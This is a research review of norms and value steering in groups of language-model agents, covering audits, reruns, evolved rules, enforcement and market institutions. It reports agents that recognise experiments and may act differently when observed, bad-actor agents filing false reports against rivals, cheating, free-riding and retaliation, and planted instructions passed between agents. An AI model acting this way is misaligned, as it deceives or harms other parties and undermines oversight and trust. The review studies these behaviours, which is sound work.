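The results for each criterion are more informative than the headline figure. Minimal control, unawareness and realism each have a failure rate above half, so nearly all studies will fail at least one of them. If results on these criteria were unrelated, only about 6 per cent of studies would pass all three. The headline figure also combines very different problems, such as lacking human data and telling agents how to behave.

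Studies of norms were slightly less likely than average to steer agents through their prompts or to be recognised by models as experiments, but they rarely compared their results with human data. Models had difficulty recognising open-ended societies, such as Smallville and Moltbook, as experiments, but most of the prompts in these studies contained steering. The two norm categories have only 13 and 27 studies and the open-ended category has ten, so a single study can change these percentages considerably.

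### Whether models know they are in an experiment

To test recognition, the researchers showed each study's prompts to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to infer the user's intention and name the social phenomenon under study. Overall, the models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases. The rate was about 84 per cent for conformity studies, 62.5 per cent for the emergence of norms and 25 per cent for open-ended societies.

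Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment reveals that there may be one to identify, so a model that names the experiment when asked may not have thought about it while playing its role. Bin Tareaf found that models' answers about recognition did not predict their behaviour in the naming game. But when the PIMMUR researchers reran an experiment on friendship, some agents cited the relevant psychological theory in their reasoning before deciding whom to like. Recognition does affect behaviour in some cases, but the 65.2 per cent figure does not measure how often this happens.

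The audit also reports that recognition rose from 50.8 per cent in a pilot review to 65.2 per cent in the full one, and concludes that the problem grows as models improve. But the pilot tested older models on 39 papers, while the full audit tested newer models on a different and much larger set of studies, whose prompts might simply have been more recognisable. Running both generations of models on the same 39 papers would show whether the newer models recognise more.

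Researchers have suggested using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data stops around 1930. Such a model could not have read about Asch's experiments or the naming game, so it might help settle the dispute over data leakage. But it would be a weaker guide to how current commercial models behave.

### Five experiments rerun

The researchers then repeated five published experiments with designs that followed their criteria.

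| Experiment | Main change | Result with the original design | Result with the new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news among 30 agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% believed the news | 32.8% believed it |
| Friendships among three agents | Agents had personalities and inferred relationships from conversation | 60.7% of groups were balanced | 34.4% were balanced |
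| A message passed along 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The meaning lasted longer | The meaning faded faster |
| Following a majority | Peers talked with the agent instead of appearing as a list of answers | Odds of switching about 1.5 times as high | Less switching |
| Growth of a friendship network | Agents met in conversation and did not see how many friends others had | A few agents became very popular | The same pattern |

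In the friendship experiment, a group is balanced if, for instance, all three agents are friends, or two friends share an enemy. In the new version, an agent that liked two agents who were enemies of each other often remarked on the conflict and stayed friends with both.

Most of these results are weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under the new designs. Fake news still convinced a third of the agents, a third of the groups were still balanced, and the network result persisted. The message chain came closest to a reversal, since agents without the instruction lost the meaning about as fast as agents told to be inaccurate.

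Some of the new designs changed several things at once. In the friendship experiment, the original agents read who liked whom, while the new ones had to work it out from conversation. The new agents may have produced fewer balanced groups because they knew less, whether or not they recognised the theory. The researchers also changed the measurement, replacing a direct question with a program that rated the tone of the agents' descriptions.

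The fake-news result is easier to interpret because the researchers removed only one instruction. It is good evidence that a prompt can produce much of the behaviour a study reports as emergent.

As in the majority experiment, agents in De Marzo and colleagues' trapped groups saw a list of opinions. If conversation weakens conformity, De Marzo and colleagues' formula may overestimate how easily groups that talk become trapped, although El and colleagues found strong conformity among agents that exchanged reasons. All five reruns used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose experiments that broke the researchers' own rules and had published code, so the results don't show what share of the 576 studies would fail a rerun.

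### How far the audit applies to agents themselves

The audit mainly targets the use of agents as stand-ins for people. According to the audit, its principles do not apply to research on whether a group of machines shows some behaviour of its own. Yet its pilot included the original naming game, and the full review counts Moltbook as an example of an open-ended society, so the boundary between the two kinds of research is not always clear.

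When a study makes claims about agents, how realistically they imitate humans matters only if the researcher compares the two. A company that deploys a thousand identical assistants has no reason to give them different personalities in a test, because the deployed assistants will not have different personalities. Instructions that steer the agents are still a problem, because a group that follows them has not developed a norm by itself. Agents may also recognize that they are in an experiment, and one that behaves well for that reason may behave differently in deployment.

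Which criteria apply depends on what the group's values are compared with. Showing that a group shares human values requires human data, while showing only that its members changed one another's positions requires controls for what they would have done alone.

### Looking for norms without assuming human ones

Comparing agents with people can also hide norms specific to machines. Many definitions of a norm require human abilities, such as sharing intentions or reasoning about others' beliefs. Anagnou and Salge argue that researchers who use such definitions will find machine norms only where these arise the way human norms do. They adapt an approach from animal research, in which researchers first look for a pattern that a group maintains and then investigate its cause.

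The first step is to test whether behaviour becomes more uniform, depends on rewards and punishments, and could have settled differently. Pricing algorithms can pass these tests without needing to understand each other. In a simulated market, they learned to keep prices high and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices.

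A single model that follows an invented majority shows what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated regularity. It is not following a norm, because the other participants are only lines of text and cannot react. People maintained the habit of conforming through approval and disapproval, and the model learned the habit from their writing.

The second step is to identify what is at stake for the agents. Some stakes exist only in the prompt, such as the points in the naming game, while others come from training. In an experiment by Bito and colleagues, five of six models conformed more when their vote had social consequences, such as when it was public or when they would keep working with the same colleagues. The models acted as if others' approval mattered, although the researchers offered no points for it.

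Anagnou and Salge propose looking for such stakes by running the same situation twice, once with an explicit score and once with an ordinary instruction, such as to get a good deal. Researchers could also compare models before and after fine-tuning, or replay the logs of a deployed system with the channels for reward and punishment removed.

So far, Anagnou and Salge have applied the tests only to published studies, most of which did not include the necessary interventions. Checking whether a pattern could have settled differently also requires enough runs. If a second outcome occurs in 5 per cent of runs, a set of 40 has about a 13 per cent chance of missing it, and researchers would then mistake a real norm for an inevitable outcome.

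The method is also limited as a measure of alignment, because it can establish that a group has a norm but not whether people should want that norm. For example, a group of agents that punished any member for reporting fraud to a human could pass every test for having a norm.

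## How the values of a group can be steered

A developer who wants to change a group's norms without changing the models' weights can change the agents' instructions, the group's rules and penalties, how the agents communicate, or which agents belong to the group. Somebody also has to decide which values the group should move towards. In most experiments the researchers decide, often just by choosing what to score.

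### Evolving a constitution

It is hard to predict how a group of agents will behave under a given list of rules. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) presents Constitutional Evolution, a method in which a program searches for good rules.

The rules governed six agents running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a grid of 36 squares. Three agents had to collect wood for a shelter, and three had to collect stone and gems for a market. On each of 40 turns, an agent could take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, the software eliminated the agent that had deposited the least.

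The search works as follows:

1. The program starts from a hostile set of rules, which tells agents to sabotage their opponents, hoard resources and look after themselves.
2. A language model reads a set of rules and its results, then writes a new version. Its prompt asks, among other things, whether agents are wasting turns.
3. The agents play the game twice under the new rules, and the program averages the results into a score.
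4. The program keeps the new rules if they beat a stored set of similar complexity, or if it has no such set yet.
5. It picks another set to rewrite, usually a high-scoring one but one time in ten at random.

Three collections of rule sets evolve side by side and exchange their best sets every five rounds, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one mediocre idea. After 30 rounds, the program returns the highest-scoring set. A search takes about 180 simulations and costs $50 to $100.

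The score is

$$S = \max(0,\; 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C)$$

where $P$ is the average share of the two projects that the agents completed, $V$ is the share of agents alive at the end, and $C$ measures attacks and thefts, reaching its maximum of 1 at ten incidents.

| Rules | Score | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
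| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

Kumar and colleagues report an improvement of 123 per cent over the vague "helpful, harmless, honest" rules. The improvement over the rules Claude wrote is smaller, about 67 per cent, and even this comparison favours the search because Claude had only one attempt and apparently lacked the scoring formula. They say that Claude knew the objective, but the published prompt describes the game without the formula. A fairer test would give Claude the formula and let it revise its rules after seeing the results.

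The evolved rule with the highest priority begins, "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Agents with the vague rules often stopped to announce what they were carrying. Each message took up a turn that an agent could have spent working, which is probably much of the reason agents that talked less scored better. Kumar and colleagues add that agents with the same specific rules can predict one another and so have less to discuss. If messages took no working time, talking less might not help at all.

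The published results don't fit the rules of the game. Agents gather one unit per turn, and a group that loses a member every ten turns has at most 180 turns in total, so it can gather at most 180 units. Completing 91 per cent of both projects takes about 273. The software presumably credited more than one unit per action. The ranking of the four sets of rules may still be right, but the figures need checking.

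The score is also a poor measure of welfare. The software eliminates four of the six agents whatever they do, so no rules can save more than two. The score mostly reflects output, and an extra 40 percentage points of output would offset the maximum penalty for violence. Under the evolved rules, agents are to deliver at once, avoid unnecessary messages and stay ahead of the weakest teammate, and one rule's stated reason for peace is that "Minimizing conflict protects score." Many people would dislike a workplace with such rules. However, the rules are in plain English, so a person can read and reject them before any agent follows them.

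### Keeping values steady during a conversation

Instructions can also lose their effect as a conversation goes on. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested this in *Model vs. User* (October 2026) with three open-weight models, each talking to a simulated user for ten turns. Each conversation involved a conflict between self-direction and security, or between universalism and power. The researchers steered the assistant towards one value while the user pushed for the same value or the opposite one.

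They steered the assistant in two main ways. One was an ordinary instruction in the prompt. The other changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

$$h' = h + \alpha a$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer of the model, $a$ is the average difference between its activations for texts expressing the two values, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push.

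Without steering, the models favoured universalism and self-direction. When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side was pushing for it. The researchers measured values with a program that reads the model's activations. They did not check its readings against human judgements of the conversations, so the exact figures are uncertain.

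The effect of steering could fade even when the user supported it. In one set of conversations, both the prompt and the user pushed a small Llama 3.1 model towards power. The model moved that way for three or four turns but favoured universalism again by the seventh. Reminders from a second model that monitored for drift prevented this reversal, but in the conflict between self-direction and security they worked no better than the original prompt. Changing the activations kept the values steadier but could make the text less coherent. When the researchers pushed the same Llama model towards security this way, its coherence fell from about 93 to 28 out of 100 as it began to repeat itself.

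Nobody has shown that these results carry over to groups. A group whose agents all have the same instruction resembles the case where the user and the assistant agree, so the agents might reinforce one another's drift back towards the model's bias. But the agents in Atif and colleagues' study drifted little over several conversations, so this is far from certain. Steering through activations also requires access to the model's internals, which operators who rent a commercial model usually lack.

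Liscio and colleagues treat both values in each conflict as legitimate, which leaves the choice to whoever runs the assistant. They warn that an operator could use the same methods to influence users without telling them.

### Building norms into agents

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to steer the group as a whole. It gave the agents living in Smallville four extra software modules, for creating, spreading, evaluating and complying with norms. The agents started with conflicting values and preferences. In every run, all of them adopted and followed some norms, and conflicts almost vanished.

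This is good evidence that such software can produce order, but weak evidence that agents would develop norms without it, since one of its modules is designed to make them comply with norms. Some residents acted as "norm entrepreneurs", who promoted norms to others and could influence which ones the group adopted. Whoever writes these characters therefore has a large influence on the group's values.

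### Why punishment is hard to sustain

Groups of people often maintain norms by punishing offenders, but punishing someone costs the punisher. Suppose an offence costs each of ten agents half a token, and one agent can prevent the next offence by spending a token on punishment. This saves the group five tokens, but the punisher spends one token to save half a token, so each agent would rather leave the punishment to someone else.

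One solution is to punish agents who fail to punish offenders. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) discusses such rules, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod called metanorms. If an agent in the example lost two tokens for ignoring an offence, it would lose less by punishing the offender. But agents would still have to enforce the metanorm, and if too few were willing to punish, offenders could take over. A metanorm also strengthens whatever norm it protects, including harmful ones such as a norm against reporting fraud.

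Ordinary punishment often fails to make language model agents more cooperative. In public goods games, players can keep their tokens or contribute them to a pool that benefits everyone. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of agents. The agents punished high contributors more, which defeats the purpose of punishment.

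Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Ng and Shen (2026) report in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* that ordinary models in this experiment contributed 69 to 94 per cent of their tokens, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models contributed only 27 to 63 per cent. Those reasoning models are now old, but the result suggests that better reasoning can make an agent better at free-riding on others' contributions.

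### Mediators, contracts and courts

Ng and Shen compared punishment with other institutions in a simulated market. Each of 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3 could produce one of three goods and benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. From round 51, the researchers added hostile agents that always cheated, until there were 16. The table shows the average benefit to an honest agent.

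| Institution | Rounds 1 to 50, no hostile agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to cut and form trading links | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 206 | 852 |
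| Paying to punish others | 189 | 685 |

The market with a mediator did best. The mediator was free to use, and neither side could cheat on a trade that both had handed to it. The market where agents could pay to punish did worst. Ng and Shen blame agents that left the punishing to others, but this can't be the full explanation. If nobody punished, this market should have done about as well as one with only messages, but it did much worse even before the hostile agents arrived. Perhaps its agents spent their gains on punishing one another, or traded less because they feared punishment.

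The researchers ran each institution only once, so the smaller differences mean little. When they reran the mediated market with hostile agents that followed a simple sabotage prompt, honest agents gained 14 per cent more than before, a difference about as large as the mediator's lead over the second-best institution.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games that reward selfish play. On a scale where 0 means that everyone acts selfishly and 1 means that everyone cooperates, the average score was 0.07 with no institution, 0.59 when agents played repeatedly with the same partner, 0.70 with a mediator and 0.80 with contracts.

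Contracts probably worked better in these games than in the market because they were simpler to use. The players voted on a single contract before each game, while agents in the market had to propose, sign and carry out contracts one by one. The market agents broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due, and they completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with only messages.

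Agents in both studies were told to maximise their own gains, so the institutions made cooperation profitable without making the agents any less selfish. There is little reason to expect the cooperation to last without the mediator. Cooperation between members can also harm outsiders. For example, a mediator or an enforceable contract would be just as useful to sellers that want to keep prices high.

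An institution that works for people may not work for agents. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets where sellers know better than their customers what the customers need. The customers seemed to decide mostly by price, so sellers got away with widespread fraud. Institutions affected welfare much less consistently than they do among people.

### When agents abuse the rules

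Agents can also use the enforcement system against each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report rule-breakers, who could then be removed. The agents marketed products, ran competing chatbot services or shared a fishery. Half of them were bad actors, which either followed aggressive prompts or ran on a model that the researchers had trained on unrelated bad advice and insecure code.

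When any report led to removal, the bad actors from the second group filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In two of the three settings, the system removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as bad ones.

The most reliable remedy gave each agent a reputation:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

Here $v$ is the number of the agent's reports that a small model confirmed, $f$ is the number it rejected, and $k$ sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at about 0.67, enough for one report to trigger a check. With $k = 3$, an agent that has filed three accurate and three false reports falls to 0.21, and four reports at that level would be needed to trigger a check. If false reports counted the same as accurate ones, the agent would still have 0.56.

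This method ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests and usually used fewer resources than checking every report. Removing any agent that filed a false report sometimes worked better, but in one test it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents also file false reports by mistake.

The tests mainly measured which agents the system removed, so they don't show that the remaining agents came to respect the rules. Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's policies and a United Nations code for fisheries, so those three organizations had largely chosen the target values.

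### Blocking an act or punishing it

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared punishment with prevention in a smaller version of Emergence AI's town. All ten agents ran on a newer Grok model than the original town's. In some runs, the software blocked crimes. In others, agents could report a crime, and a proven report led to a penalty. The table gives totals for five runs of each kind.

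| Enforcement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Penalties, with proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Penalties, with proof from a signed record of every act | 260 | 9 |
| Software refuses crimes | 0 | 0 |

Penalties seemed to restrain most agents but not Anchor, whose profile includes an instruction to provoke conflict. In a follow-up where agents could file reports from anywhere in town, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. Offenders typically committed their next crime one hour of game time after a penalty, and they also attacked the agents that had reported them. The penalties were too small to make crime unprofitable. An offender gained 80 points of influence from a crime and lost 210 if a report was proven, but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report led to a conviction, offenders lost an average of only about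 69 points per crime.

Blocking crimes worked because the software did not run the commands, whatever the agents wanted. This improves conduct without changing values, and Anchor kept trying to commit crimes. The method also covers only acts that a program can recognise, so a misleading message would get through. In one run with a limited allowance for each crime, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching.

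How well enforcement works also depends on who runs it. When the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one run the system dishonestly, that organisation allowed 71 crimes by its own agent, Anchor, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When each organisation checked every act for itself, the same tricks failed in all five runs. This is the strongest argument for the researchers' own product, a shared record called CoordX. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, but they registered their plans in advance and published all 79 main runs. They did not test whether rewriting Anchor's profile would have prevented most of the crime. In a town with a single owner, that would be the easiest remedy.

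### Changing what agents see of each other

A developer can also influence a group without giving it new rules. Asking agents to answer before they see other agents' answers, or showing them fewer of those answers, can weaken the pull towards consensus, as the experiments on debate and majority pressure showed.

Giving agents more information about each other does not always increase cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues had agents change partners every round and showed them how each new partner had recently behaved. Cooperation was 0.32 on their scale, but only 0.23 when agents could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. In theory, the extra detail should help agents tell a selfish act from a justified punishment. But agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so they were evidently not using reputation as intended.

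Agents can also use messages to attack a group. The most damaging agents in Ng and Shen's mediated market mentioned a real trade, then added a claim about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. A public record of trades protects against false claims of fact but not against insinuations like these. The same agents also made tempting offers and then cheated. Over the whole run, honest agents' gains fell by 13 per cent, although the market survived.

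Filters can stop some harmful messages. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite an experiment in which signing and cleaning messages between agents cut the success rate of planted instructions from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent. But restricting messages too much could prevent a group from using what its members know. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a test by Anthropic in which groups often missed facts that only one member had, and accuracy ranged from 17 to about 85 per cent depending on the model.

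The person who designs the communication system can also influence a group unintentionally. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, limiting who could meet whom reversed a preference between pronouns.

### Changing who belongs to the group

Adding a committed minority can move a group to a new norm with little effort, but the share of committed agents needed varies widely, and the change can be hard to undo if the norm turns out to be a mistake. The experiments that measured this share used names and short opinion labels. A norm that requires agents to give something up, such as sharing food, might need many more committed members. On an open platform, anyone who can register enough agents can steer the group toward a norm of their choice.

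Mixing different models can weaken conformity, though it does little to reduce a bias that the models share. It can also make cooperation harder. In Tewolde and colleagues' mixed groups, GPT-4o performed worst by a wide margin. It sometimes identified the best move but chose at random anyway, to remain unpredictable. Cooperation may have been harder in these groups because they included a weaker model, rather than because the models were different.

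In a simulation, users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. With a mediator or contracts, cooperation rose to almost 1, and with repeated play it reached 0.99. With no institution, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Selecting members by their results strengthens whatever behaviour the rules reward, so a developer who replaces poor performers should first make sure the rules reward the right behaviour. Selection can also reduce variety, as in one game with contracts where other models eventually displaced three of the original six.
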